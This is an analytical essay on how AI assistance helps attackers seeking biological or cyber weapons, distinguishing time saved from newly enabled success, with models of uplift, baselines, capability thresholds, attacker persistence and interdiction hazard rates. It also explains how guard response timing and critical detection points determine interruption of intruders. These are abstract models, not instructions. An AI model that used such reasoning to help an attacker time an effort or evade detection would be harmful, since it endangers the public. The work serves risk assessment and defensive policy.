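# Time saved and success newly enabled: two ways AI can help a patient attacker

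## Uplift, patient attackers and the question of time

AI can help an attacker complete an attack that he would never have completed without it, or save him time on one that he might have completed anyway. The first kind of help is the familiar worry, in which an amateur uses a chatbot to do something far beyond his training, but the second is harder to judge.

A team of trained scientists with steady funding might need six years to build a biological weapon, but only eighteen months with an AI system that helps them plan experiments, search the literature and work out why a step failed. Government-paid hackers might need two years to break into the software that a foreign electricity company relies on, but only three months with AI. Both teams already had the skill, money and will to carry on, and AI saved them time. Has AI made the world more dangerous if they might have finished anyway?

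The figures are invented, but AI assistance to attackers is real. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) cite industry reports that AI models can increasingly support offensive cyber work, as well as the first cases of real-world misuse.

### Uplift and the baseline

Researchers use the word *uplift* for the difference that AI access makes to what an attacker can achieve. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) express it as the harm expected if a developer releases its AI assistant minus the harm expected if the developer never releases it. A chatbot that gives a chemist an answer from a textbook he already owns therefore provides very little uplift, even if the answer looks alarming.

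Not everyone uses "uplift" in this sense. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents, a RAND paper applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, harmful or not, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. For weapons and intrusions, the relevant sense is the one about help to attackers.

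The *baseline* is the tools, people and knowledge that an assessor assumes the attacker has without the AI system. If it is wrong or missing, the measurement means little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. No group worked from the internet alone, so nobody could tell how much of the students' results came from the chatbots and how much they could have found with an ordinary search engine. Later studies added this comparison. Peppin and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that AI adds beyond that from tools people can already get.

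The internet available to a comparison group changes over time. Some developers try to keep AI out of the comparison by allowing the group without AI only "2023 level online resources". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities, explain why this is difficult. Search engines now include AI, and AI has written some of the pages they find, so researchers have to block sites or find another workaround. In cyber security, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses attackers with little or no AI as its baseline. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some comparison groups they heard about had only basic search, while others could use human experts or alternative software. One interviewee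 gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers already had autocomplete, so a study of Copilot measures its benefit over autocomplete rather than over having no tool at all.

The time AI saves the six-year team depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the team would need six years with the open internet, four years with the AI tools of 2023, and eighteen months with the newest system. The newest system then saves four and a half years compared with the open internet and two and a half compared with the tools of 2023. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much AI as a whole has changed the team's prospects, while the second measures the change since 2023. A company deciding whether to release one more model may prefer to compare it with rival products already on sale, in which case the saving could be a few weeks.

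Moving the baseline forward with the technology creates its own danger, which someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the "boiling frog" problem. If assessors compare each new model only with the previous one, and each takes six months off the team's work, no single release looks serious, but after eight releases the work takes two years instead of six.

The baseline also includes people and equipment. Peppin and colleagues stress that getting information is an early step, and that an attacker also needs materials, hands-on experience and a laboratory. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and the access. For anyone else, AI would have to make up for a great deal before it changed the outcome. A state institute can hire people who have the skills and buy the equipment. Its baseline is therefore high, and much of what AI can still add is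 speed, which is why the question of time arises chiefly with strong attackers.

### What a capability threshold is for

The argument over baselines has practical consequences because AI companies act on the result, or have promised to. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, reviewed companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

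A developer usually starts with a threat model, which is a plausible way an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. It works out what capabilities the system would need for that to happen and sets those as the threshold. It then tests its models, and when one comes close to the threshold, the developer is supposed to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) and restrict what users can get out of it. Many of the policies also set conditions for withholding a release or halting development. Governments have taken up the idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and assess their thresholds.

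Anyone who writes a threshold has to decide which kind of help counts. If only newly enabled success counts, meaning a chance of success that the attacker could never have reached without AI, an AI system could cut the work of every competent weapons team by three quarters without meeting the threshold. If all time saved counts, even a good reference manager might meet it. The threshold also depends on the baseline, and the policies that METR reviewed used different ones. OpenAI measured against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind measured against a world without generative AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds also leave it unclear whether the humans in the comparison have AI assistance.

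### The patient attacker

A *patient attacker* is a person, group or state that is willing to work for years towards one attack and has no deadline of its own. State weapons programmes are the clearest example. Some private groups have also had enough money and followers to qualify, and the best known is the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo. In cyber security, patient attackers are state-backed intruders, whom the industry calls "advanced persistent threats". They probe a target slowly and try to stay once they are inside. A single person can be patient too, but has less money to live on and nobody to take over if he falls ill.

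The impulsive lone attacker, at the other end, gives up within weeks. Clymer and colleagues base their example on someone near that end, a "novice" or "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count his effort as an attempt only if he puts more than two weeks into it. How much longer he lasts varies, and they leave it to experts to estimate the spread. All of this is assumed for the model, not drawn from observing real attackers.

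For an impulsive attacker, saving time can also make success possible. Suppose the job takes a year and he loses interest after a month. Without AI he fails, but if AI cuts the job to three weeks, he may well finish. A patient attacker would have stayed for the year, and perhaps for six, so the same saving does not obviously change whether he succeeds.

Patience is still a matter of degree. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* uses the example of a highly dedicated actor with only a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure to help calculate how many participants an experiment needs. Laboratory work fails often, and if that 1% chance applies anew after each failure, the actor has only about an even chance of still trying after 69 failures.

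Loss of resolve is one form of *attrition*, in which an effort ends from within. Attackers can also run out of money, lose an irreplaceable specialist, or get a new leader who decides that the project is not worth the trouble.

*Interdiction* is an outside act that stops the effort, such as police arresting the team, customs officers seizing a shipment, a defender evicting the intruders from a network, or a hostile air force bombing the plant. The attacker may be capable of finishing when it happens.

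### Would he have succeeded anyway?

People who think about the six-year team tend to reach quickly for one of two answers.

One answer is that the team had the skill, money and will to succeed anyway, so AI only made the attack happen sooner. Uplift is the difference between what happens with AI and what happens without it, and that difference looks small if the attack takes place either way. Nearly every useful tool saves time, including search engines and laboratory robots, and few people would say that a search engine gave a state its weapons programme. Restrictions on anything that speeds up biology or programming would fall mostly on honest biologists and programmers, while the states they were meant to slow down could wait or build their own tools. On this view, effort is better spent on stopping amateurs, for whom AI may decide whether an attack happens at all.

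The other answer is that most long efforts never finish, so saying the team would have succeeded "anyway" assumes the point in dispute. A team that plans for six years has to keep its funding, its people and its secret for that long, and each year is another chance for the police, a foreign intelligence service or a disillusioned member to end the project. At eighteen months, the team has to last only a quarter as long. On this view, the team had only some chance of succeeding, possibly a poor one, and AI has improved that chance without teaching anybody anything new.

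Much of the disagreement is about facts. If nineteen in twenty such teams have a working weapon after six years, the first answer is nearly right and AI has added little to the chance of an attack. If only one in five does, a shorter effort could succeed much more often, provided that AI speeds up the steps that delay the team and that the other four teams failed for reasons a faster effort would have avoided. A team that lacked the ability would have failed at any speed. Some disagreement would remain even if everyone knew the exact failure rate, because an attack that was certain to happen may still do more harm if it happens four years sooner.

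The same answer does not have to fit every attacker. The first answer suits a secure state that can fund a laboratory indefinitely and that no foreign power dares to attack. It suits a group much less well if that group is under surveillance, relies on donations and has only two or three people who know how to do the work.

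## Time saved and newly enabled success defined

A secure state and a group that lives on donations may benefit very differently from the same AI system, partly because the state can stay with a project for much longer. Comparing them requires knowing how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested. Clymer and colleagues describe this with a *time-cost curve*, which plots the probability of success, p(t), against the time invested in an attempt, t.

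The curve starts near zero and rises, because more time allows more attempts and practice. It often then flattens at a level called the *ceiling*. Suppose half of all teams with a certain background would succeed if they kept working indefinitely. The other half lack something that more time would not give them, such as a material nobody will sell them or the ability to see what they are doing wrong. The ceiling for teams with this background is 50%.

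*Time saved* is a reduction in the time an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success. On the graph, the curve moves to the left. If AI makes all the work four times faster, the attacker has the same chance after one year as he would have had after four without it, so the new curve is p(4t). If AI removes a year of preparation and changes nothing else, every point on the curve moves left by one year. The ceiling stays at 50% in both cases.

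*Newly enabled success* is success the attacker could not have reached without AI, however long he worked, because AI raises the ceiling on his chance of success. If the ceiling rises from 50% to 90%, no amount of extra time without AI would have raised his chance above 50%, so it makes no sense to ask how many years AI saved him in reaching a higher chance.

### A model of uplift that includes time

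Clymer and colleagues work out the expected harm, with and without an AI assistant, from four quantities:

- a, the number of attempts expected in a year
- D, the damage expected from a successful attempt
- f_T(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest, which shows how many give up after a month, how many after a year, and so on
- p(t), the time-cost curve

The expected harm, or risk, is

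R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where the integral covers all lengths of effort from zero upwards. It takes the chance of success at each length of effort, weights it by the share of attackers who put in that much, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage turns it into expected harm per year.

An assessor does this calculation once with the curve for attackers who have the AI assistant and once with the curve for attackers who do not. The difference is the uplift:

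U = aD ∫ [p_AI(t) − p_none(t)] f_T(t) dt

The paper's equation for the risk without AI mistakenly uses the with-AI curve instead of p_none, the no-AI curve that the text defines for this purpose. As printed, the equation would make the uplift from an assistant with no safeguards exactly zero. The formula above corrects this by using p_none.

Clymer and colleagues restrict the model to novices who work for more than two weeks. They also assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent of one another, and that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt requires. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all of them can err on the side of caution.

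The assumption about time is strong. It means AI cannot attract more attackers, make them more persistent or make a successful attack more damaging. Read strictly, it also means AI can only move the curve to the left. The formula is less restrictive because it allows p_AI(t) to have any shape, including one with a higher ceiling.

### Two years and twenty years

An invented example shows how much depends on the attacker's patience. Let the curve be

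p(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where c is the ceiling and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the pace. Take c = 0.5 and τ = 4 years. Half of all teams like this one would then never succeed, and the other half would need four years on average. An attacker who gives up after two years has a 20% chance, while one who stays for twenty has 50%.

Now suppose the attacker gets one of two AI systems. The first makes his work four times faster, so τ falls to one year. The second doesn't change his pace but raises the ceiling to 90%.

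| Attacker gives up after | Without AI | Work four times faster | Ceiling raised to 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 43% | 35% | 78% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 89% | 90% |

Speed helps an attacker who quits after two years more than a higher ceiling does, because he leaves before getting near his ceiling. For an attacker who stays for twenty years, speed adds less than half a percentage point to his chance of success, provided nobody stops him, while a higher ceiling adds nearly 40 points. An attacker who would stay for three years has about a 47.5% chance of success with either system.

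Speed still saves the patient attacker years of work. He reaches a 40% chance of success after 1.6 years instead of 6.4. But by the end of his twenty years, he is hardly more likely to have succeeded than he would have been without the speedup.

Raising the ceiling also saves time. With the ceiling at 90%, the attacker reaches a 40% chance of success after 2.4 years, although he works no faster than before. Finding that AI has saved people time therefore does not show, when measuring uplift, that their ceiling has stayed the same. Together, the two kinds of help raise the two-year attacker's chance from 20% to 78%, more than the sum of their separate gains.

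A real population contains both sorts of attacker, and the integral sums over both. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, eight by attackers who quit after two years and two by attackers who stay for twenty. Without AI, they succeed 2.6 times a year on average. That rises to 4.5 if AI speeds up their work and 4.6 if it raises their ceiling, an uplift of about two successes a year in either case. The eight impatient attackers account for almost all of the gain from speed, but the two patient ones account for nearly two-fifths of the gain from the higher ceiling.

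### Estimates for novices

Nobody has measured these curves for real attackers, but Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates both halves of the calculation for lone attackers who want to start an epidemic. He thinks about 32% of those who put in at least a month of effort would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. He bases this on past terrorist plots and a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters, and uses data on how long people keep up diets and gym memberships as a rough check. His estimates are very uncertain, and his range for the two-year share is 1% to 20%.

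The survey also measured how respondents expected the chance of success to rise with time. They considered people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who have the equipment they need and face no police interference. The median estimate of these people's chance of completing the laboratory work was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

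Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough version of the integral. Of a thousand graduates who have each put in a month, about 680 stop before three months and are assumed to fail. Another 160 stop between three and six months and produce about one success, if they have the chance that goes with three months. The 80 who stop between six and twelve months produce about three, and the 80 who last a year or more produce five or six. The total is about ten successes, or 1%, which is also Righetti's overall estimate for this group. By his own calculation, 63% of the successes come from people who put in at least a year.

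If AI made the work four times faster and changed nothing else, three months of work would achieve as much as a year does today. The 320 graduates who last at least three months would then produce at least 22 successes, more than twice the previous total, without counting anyone who gives up sooner. Righetti similarly argues that to raise novices' success rate by much, AI would have to help the people who would otherwise stop after three to six months, because few novices last longer.

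These figures do not show where the ceiling is, because the chance of success is still rising after twelve months. Righetti ends his analysis at two years because a novice with that much patience could train as an expert. He puts the success rate of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology at about 20%. A ceiling therefore applies only at an attacker's present skill level, which a patient attacker can raise.

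### Hard cases

Some kinds of help do not fit easily under either heading. Suppose a job would take a small team 500 years and AI cuts it to five. Strictly speaking, AI has only saved time, since the team would have finished eventually, but no team works for 500 years. With a ceiling of 50% and τ at 500 years, an attacker who keeps trying for twenty years has a 2% chance of success, and even after sixty years his chance is less than 6%. If AI makes the work a hundred times faster, his chance after twenty years rises to 49%.

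This is more than a convenience. "However long he worked" must mean the longest time that this kind of attacker would actually spend. The formula of Clymer and colleagues already handles time this way. Its f_T(t) is zero at 500 years, so the curve there has no effect on the risk. Whether AI saves time or newly enables success also depends on how many people share the work. A state that can divide the job among a hundred people might finish within ten years without AI, so the same system would save it time.

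A second difficulty comes from skills that an attacker could hire. Suppose a team lacks a skill that only a few hundred people in the world have, and could wait until it recruits one of them. If its chance of doing so is 5% a year, it has a 23% chance of finding somebody within five years and a 64% chance within twenty. If the team is willing to wait twenty years, an AI system that supplies the skill saves it a long wait in most cases, but in more than a third it provides a skill the team would never have found. For a team that would give up after five years, the AI system mostly provides a chance of success that the team would not otherwise have had.

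If every specialist would refuse, waiting achieves nothing, and the AI system raises the limit on what both teams can achieve. The system is the same in all of these cases, but the number of specialists who would agree differs, and testing the system can't reveal that number.

An outside deadline can put a patient attacker in the position of an impatient one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers may need to succeed quickly, and that defenders may win simply by delaying them until a crisis is over or until data is final and nobody can corrupt it. Suppose a crisis will last three months and the intruders are on the original curve, with a ceiling of 50% and τ at four years. Even if they are willing to work for twenty years, they have a 3% chance of succeeding before the crisis ends. Working four times faster would raise that to 11%, while a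 ceiling of 90% would raise it to only 5%.

Intruders who expect a crisis can begin years in advance, which makes the deadline matter much less. Speed helps them most when they could not have foreseen the opportunity.

### Attackers who would not have started

In the cases so far, the attacker is already at work, but AI can also affect who begins an attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) explains that an attacker goes ahead only if he expects to gain more than he spends.

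Suppose a criminal group is considering an intrusion that would be worth $10 million to it and has a 40% chance of success, so the expected gain is $4 million. The work consists of ten tasks that cost $500,000 each. The total of $5 million is more than the expected gain, so the group drops the idea. AI then cuts the time and cost of every task by 30%, which lowers the total to $3.5 million, and the group goes ahead.

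None of the ten savings looks important by itself, and AI has not made any previously impossible task possible. The group could always have had its 40% chance, but it was unwilling to spend the time required without AI. By the definitions, AI has only saved time, yet the chance of an attack has risen from zero to 40%. An assessor who asks only whether AI has made some step newly possible would miss this increase.

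*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes a way to notice such changes. Economists track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year, and researchers could similarly track the cost of a fixed "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves. They would look at every stage of an attack, including slow ones such as finding an unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. Tracking the whole basket would reveal ten savings of 30% that nobody would notice one at a time.

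The same economics affects how long an attacker keeps going. Suppose that the prize is again 10 million dollars, that each year of work costs half a million, and that the attacker on the original curve must decide at the outset how many years to pay for. Each further year adds less to his chance of success than the one before, and after about 3.7 years, when his chance is 30%, more work is no longer worth the money. If AI makes the work four times faster, he does best to pay for only 2.3 years, but his chance rises to 45%, so he is more dangerous even though he looks less patient. Clymer and colleagues' model leaves out this change in how long he works because it uses the same distribution of time with and without AI.

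It also leaves out newcomers, because the number of attempts, a, is the same with AI as without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It too multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, but it allows AI to change any of the three. In its main calculations for cyber attacks, AI adds attempts and, for some types of attack, makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The paper presents its inputs as illustrations, so the structure of the calculation is more useful than the totals.

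*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further and separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes per year. Across its nine scenarios, attackers, attempts, success rates and damage all contribute to the uplift, and no single factor accounts for most of it. The estimates come from language models simulating experts and, for one scenario, also from human experts. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success.

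Righetti makes a similar allowance for biological attacks. He reasons that people are less likely to try a project they expect to take a year with a 1% chance of success than one they expect to take three months with a 20% chance. In a scenario where AI helps novices a great deal, he therefore doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year, from about 0.03 per million to 0.06. The doubling is a judgement, and he considers the number of people who would want to carry out such an attack one of the hardest quantities to estimate.

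There are other reasons to expect more attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that more people will be able to launch more cyber attacks for less money. It adds that AI may make it harder to tell who was responsible, which would make more of them willing to take the risk. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* similarly argues that as the cost of acquiring a dangerous AI capability falls, more actors have a reason to want it.

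Newcomers will probably be less committed than the people who were already trying, which can make the success rate misleading. In the earlier example, AI made the work four times faster, and ten attempts a year produced 4.5 successes. If the same speed-up attracts ten more attackers who all quit after six months, each with a 20% chance of success, they add about two successes. The average success rate falls from 45% to 32%, while the number of successful attacks rises from 4.5 to 6.4. Somebody who looked only at the success rate might conclude that AI had made attackers less effective.

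New attackers also change the result when everyone is perfectly patient. Speed does not improve the chances of people who would have stayed for twenty years anyway, but if it doubles the number of people who start, it doubles the expected harm.

### What "would eventually succeed" can mean

People who think time saved is harmless often say that a patient attacker would eventually have succeeded. They may mean that success was certain, probable, or only possible. Each of these is a claim about the height of the curve's ceiling.

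If an attacker would certainly succeed without AI, because he never gives up and nobody stops him, AI cannot make him more likely to succeed. Any extra harm he does with AI must come from attacking sooner or from having time to attack again.

When success without AI was only probable, AI can newly enable success as well as save time. If the ceiling is 80%, one team in five would never have succeeded, and an AI system that helps such a team succeed has newly enabled its success. Most teams with this ceiling "would have succeeded anyway", but that isn't true of the teams whose outcome AI changed.

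The weakest claim is that the attacker might have succeeded without AI. An expert who says that a determined group could eventually build a weapon may mean a 1% chance. If AI raises that to 50%, almost all of the resulting danger is new. This claim is also the easiest to support, since it requires only that one earlier group succeeded or that no known obstacle makes success impossible. That evidence doesn't justify reasoning as though the attacker would certainly have succeeded.

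Even when the ceiling is 100%, success is certain only for an attacker who never gives up. Suppose the invented example had that ceiling instead of 50%, with τ still at four years. The attacker who quits after two years would have a 39% chance of success, and working four times faster would raise it to 86%. Without the speedup, most attackers like him would fail, although they would have succeeded if they had carried on for long enough.

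## Why a shorter effort is more likely to survive interdiction and attrition

In the earlier example, working four times faster raised the chance of success by less than half a percentage point for an attacker willing to keep trying for twenty years. That example assumed that nobody would stop him. If an arrest, sabotage or the loss of a key member can end the work, speed helps patient attackers too.

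### Survival at a constant hazard

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per unit of time that interdiction or attrition ends an effort that is still under way. The hazards from the two sources add, so a group that faces a hazard of 0.15 a year from the police and 0.10 a year from quarrels, illness and lack of money has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, or about 2% a month. Its chance of being stopped within a year is 22%, slightly less than 25%, because each month's risk applies only if the group has survived the earlier months.

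If the hazard rate stays constant and the work takes a fixed time T, the chance of surviving until the work is finished is

S = e^(−hT)

At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, an effort that takes six years has a 22% chance of surviving, and one that takes a year has a 78% chance. *Exposure*, the total risk that an effort is stopped before it finishes, is therefore 78% for the six-year effort and 22% for the one-year effort. If AI cuts the work from six years to one, the group is 3.5 times as likely to finish.

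These are chances of surviving, not of succeeding. With a ceiling of 50%, the chances of success are 11% and 39%, still a ratio of 3.5.

The hazard rate of 0.25 is only an illustration, and the benefit of speed depends heavily on it.

| Hazard rate per year | Survives six years | Survives one year | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 99% | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 78% | 3.5 |
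| 1 | 0.25% | 37% | 148 |

A secure state might be near the top of the table, where saving five years barely changes its chances. A group that police are actively hunting might be near the bottom, with almost no chance of lasting six years but a fair chance of lasting one.

### When nobody knows how long the work will take

A team rarely knows in advance when it will finish. Suppose the completion time is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean T, so that the team is equally likely to finish in any month, provided it has not finished already. The chance of finishing before anyone stops it is then

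S = 1/(1 + hT)

The formula gives the chance that a team finishes before interdiction or attrition stops it. With a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, that chance is 40% if the work takes six years on average and 80% if it takes one. A team that needs six years on average finishes at a rate of one-sixth a year, or about 0.17, while interdiction and attrition end its work at a rate of 0.25. The combined rate is about 0.42, and completions make up 40% of it.

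The average length is still six years, but the chance of surviving to the end has risen from 22% to 40% because some teams get lucky and finish early. If nobody stopped them, about 15% of teams would finish within one year and 28% within two, and these teams run little risk in that time. Other teams would need fifteen years and will almost certainly be stopped, but they lose less than the lucky teams gain because their chances would have been poor even at six years.

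Speed matters less in this version, only doubling the chance of success, because a slow team already had some chance of finishing early. The formulas differ most at high hazard rates. With exponential completion times, working six times faster can raise the chance of success at most sixfold, while with fixed times the increase has no limit.

For most long efforts, the fixed-time formula is probably the better guide. A project with many successive steps is unlikely to finish in a sixth of its expected time, because nearly every step would have to go unusually fast. If the work consists of ten steps with exponentially distributed lengths and the same average, the chance of survival is 25% when the whole effort averages six years and 78% when it averages one year, close to the figures for a fixed length.

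*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models terrorist plots as a race between completion and detection. In its main example, plots take a year on average and the government has 30 undercover agents, about half of whom are busy with plots they have already found. The others find each remaining plot at a combined rate of 1.5 a year, so 60% of plots are stopped and 40% end in an attack. The six-year team has the same 40% chance of finishing because a hazard rate of 0.25 a year over six years gives the same product, hT, as a rate of 1.5 over one year.

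Kaplan's equations also show that a defender with limited staff may offset part of the attacker's gain from shorter plots. If plots took two months instead of a year and the hazard rate stayed at 1.5, 80% would succeed. But agents who catch fewer plots have more time to look for others. In the example, about 23 agents would be free instead of 15, which would lower the success rate to 72%. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect could matter wherever investigators have more leads than they can follow.

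### Interdiction as a shortage of time

Clymer and colleagues' model of uplift uses the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. An arrest after three years affects the calculation the same way as a loss of interest after three years, because in both cases the attacker gets only as far along the time-cost curve as three years of work allows. The distribution can therefore describe the time attackers actually get, whatever ends their effort.

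At a hazard rate of 0.25, an attacker who would never give up gets an average of four years before something stops him. With the curve used earlier, which has a ceiling c and a pace τ, his chance of success is

c/(1 + hτ)

The table applies this to the attacker who would stay for twenty years. As before, he starts with a ceiling of 50% and a τ of four years.

| | Without AI | Work four times faster | Ceiling raised to 90% | Both |
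|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops him | 50% | 50% | 89% | 90% |
| Hazard rate of 0.25 a year | 25% | 40% | 45% | 72% |

The time saved by using the AI system now adds 15 percentage points to his chance of success, even though the system has not changed what that chance would be with unlimited, uninterrupted time. He is as willing to wait as before, but he can no longer be sure that he will be able to.

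Some attackers can start again after being stopped. A state may rebuild a bombed plant, and intruders may find another way into a network. If every interruption sends them back to the beginning, the average time until they complete an uninterrupted run of length T is (e^(hT) − 1)/h, where h is the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 0.25 per year, a project that needs six uninterrupted years takes almost 14 years on average, while one that needs a single year takes about 1.1. An AI system that cuts the work from six years to one therefore brings the attack forward by nearly 13 years on average. The assumption of a full restart is extreme, because people usually keep some of their knowledge when they lose their equipment.

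### What guards know about delay

People who protect nuclear sites have long tried to measure how much time an attacker needs. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method developed at Sandia, an American national laboratory, for estimating whether guards can reach an intruder before he finishes. The user divides the intruder's route into tasks and enters the time each one takes, the chance of detecting him at each one, and the time the guards need to respond. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, gives the result as the probability that the guards receive an alarm while they still have time to respond.

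*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the example of a saboteur whose route takes 10.6 minutes and passes three sensors. The guards need four minutes to reach him, and an alarm reaches them nine times in ten. When he passes the first sensor, he still needs 7.6 minutes, which gives the guards plenty of time, but that sensor has only a 30% chance of detecting him. The second has a 97% chance, but by then he needs only 3.6 minutes, so the guards usually arrive just too late. The third is as likely to detect him as the second, but it is almost useless because he is then six seconds from his goal. Overall, the guards have a 35% chance of interrupting him.

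If the guards can arrive in two minutes, their chance of interrupting the intruder rises to 91% with the same sensors, because an alarm from the second one now leaves enough time. If the intruder does everything twice as fast, the chance falls to about 40% even with that response time, because the second alarm again tends to come too late.

In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, Matter (2007) calls this the principle of timely detection. The "critical detection point" is the last point at which detection still leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder, and only detection up to that point counts towards the chance of interruption. The guards must also overpower the intruder, so Matter multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that they do.

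Saving time can also let a group finish before a months-long investigation leads to arrests, but only if the remaining work becomes shorter than the investigation. Suppose an unusual purchase alerts the police, who then need six months to identify the group and make arrests. If the group has eight months of work left, the police catch it, but if AI cuts that to five months, the police are too late. If AI instead cut the remaining work from four years to eight months, it would save more than three years, but the police would still catch the group.

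Kaplan's model assumes that agents always stop a plot they have detected, although in his example they need another three months on average to do it. That assumption is reasonable when plots take a year. When plots take two months, many would be over before the agents could act, and more than 72% would succeed.

Delaying an intruder helps the guards only if they can detect him. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013), an interview with Garcia, quotes her rule that "delay without detection is not effective". A thick wall with no sensor slows an intruder, but he can take as long as he likes to get through it. Similarly, if nobody is watching a weapons project and it has no serious internal problems, its hazard rate is close to zero, and finishing sooner does little for its chance of success.

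### Measuring success in weeks of delay

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, apply similar thinking to an effort that takes years. They imagine a country secretly building its first small batch of nuclear weapons and break the project into about 200 tasks, many of which cannot start until others are complete. A defender with limited resources chooses which tasks to delay, for example through embargoes, diplomacy or sabotage. The country sees the delays and rearranges its plans to finish as early as possible. It can spend more on some tasks or switch to another technology. The defender's best plan delays completion the longest.

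In the case study, the country finishes in 260 weeks, or five years, without interference. If the defender delays two well-chosen tasks, it needs 348 weeks, which is 34% longer. Keeping the interference secret, so that the country does not adjust its plans, raises this only to 356 weeks. The costs are fictitious and the delays are assumptions, so the figures do not predict how long a real project would take. But they show that even a country that knows exactly what the defender has done can be unable to recover most of the lost time.

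Brown and colleagues value delay partly because diplomacy may take months or years to work. They do not include a constant risk of being stopped, but adding the hazard rate from the earlier examples means that delay also makes the project less likely to survive to completion. At a rate of 0.25 a year, the project has a 29% chance of surviving 260 weeks and a 19% chance of surviving 348. The 88 weeks of delay would therefore prevent about a third of the successes that would otherwise have occurred.

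An AI system that took 88 weeks off the delayed project would undo all of this. If the delay counts as a success for the defender, it is hard to treat an equal saving of time as harmless, at least when both affect the same project. Delay has some value to defenders even if, as is often true, they settle for it because they cannot achieve anything better.

In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015), a later version of the problem that allows for chance, a country tries to minimize the expected duration of its project. If the country also faces a constant hazard, the project's chance of survival depends on more than its expected duration. A project with an exponentially distributed completion time averaging six years is nearly twice as likely to survive as one that always takes six years. A country that fears being bombed might reasonably prefer a risky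 plan that could finish in two years to a dependable one that takes six.

### Detection that does not depend on time

The survival formulas assume that risk builds up month by month. Attrition largely works this way, since members can lose heart whether or not the group is active. An informer already inside the group may also talk at any time.

Other risks come from particular acts. In EASI, each task has its own chance of detection, which does not depend on how long the task takes. An intruder who runs through a door sets off the same sensor as one who walks. A group that places a suspicious order runs the same risk from that order whether the project takes one year or six.

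Suppose the work requires n such acts and each has a chance q of exposing the group. The chance of getting through all of them is

S = (1 − q)^n

If each of 30 acts carries a 5% risk, the group has a 21% chance of surviving them all. That is almost the same as its chance of surviving six years at a hazard rate of 0.25 per year, but here working faster doesn't improve the odds unless the group can finish before the authorities respond. An analyst who applies e^(−hT) without checking whether the risk comes from elapsed time or from individual acts could badly overestimate how much AI has helped this group.

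Most efforts probably face both kinds of risk. If they are independent, the chance of surviving is

S = e^(−hT)(1 − q)^n

With a hazard rate of 0.25 per year and 30 acts that each carry a 5% risk of ending the effort, the chance of survival is 5% over six years and 17% over one. Finishing in one year instead of six still multiplies the chance by 3.5, but the risk from the acts means it is at most 21% however fast the group works.

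### Hazards that bunch together

Even a risk that depends on time need not be constant. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, examined plots that ended in an arrest or an actual or attempted attack between September 2001 and June 2011. He could estimate start dates for 30 of them. A model with two phases fitted the data significantly better than one in which plots end at a constant rate (p = 0.006). In the first phase, the plotters choose a target and a method, and in the second they make their arrangements and carry out the attack. In his simplest two-phase model, the rate at which plots end rises from about 4% a month one month into a plot to about 15% a month after nine months.

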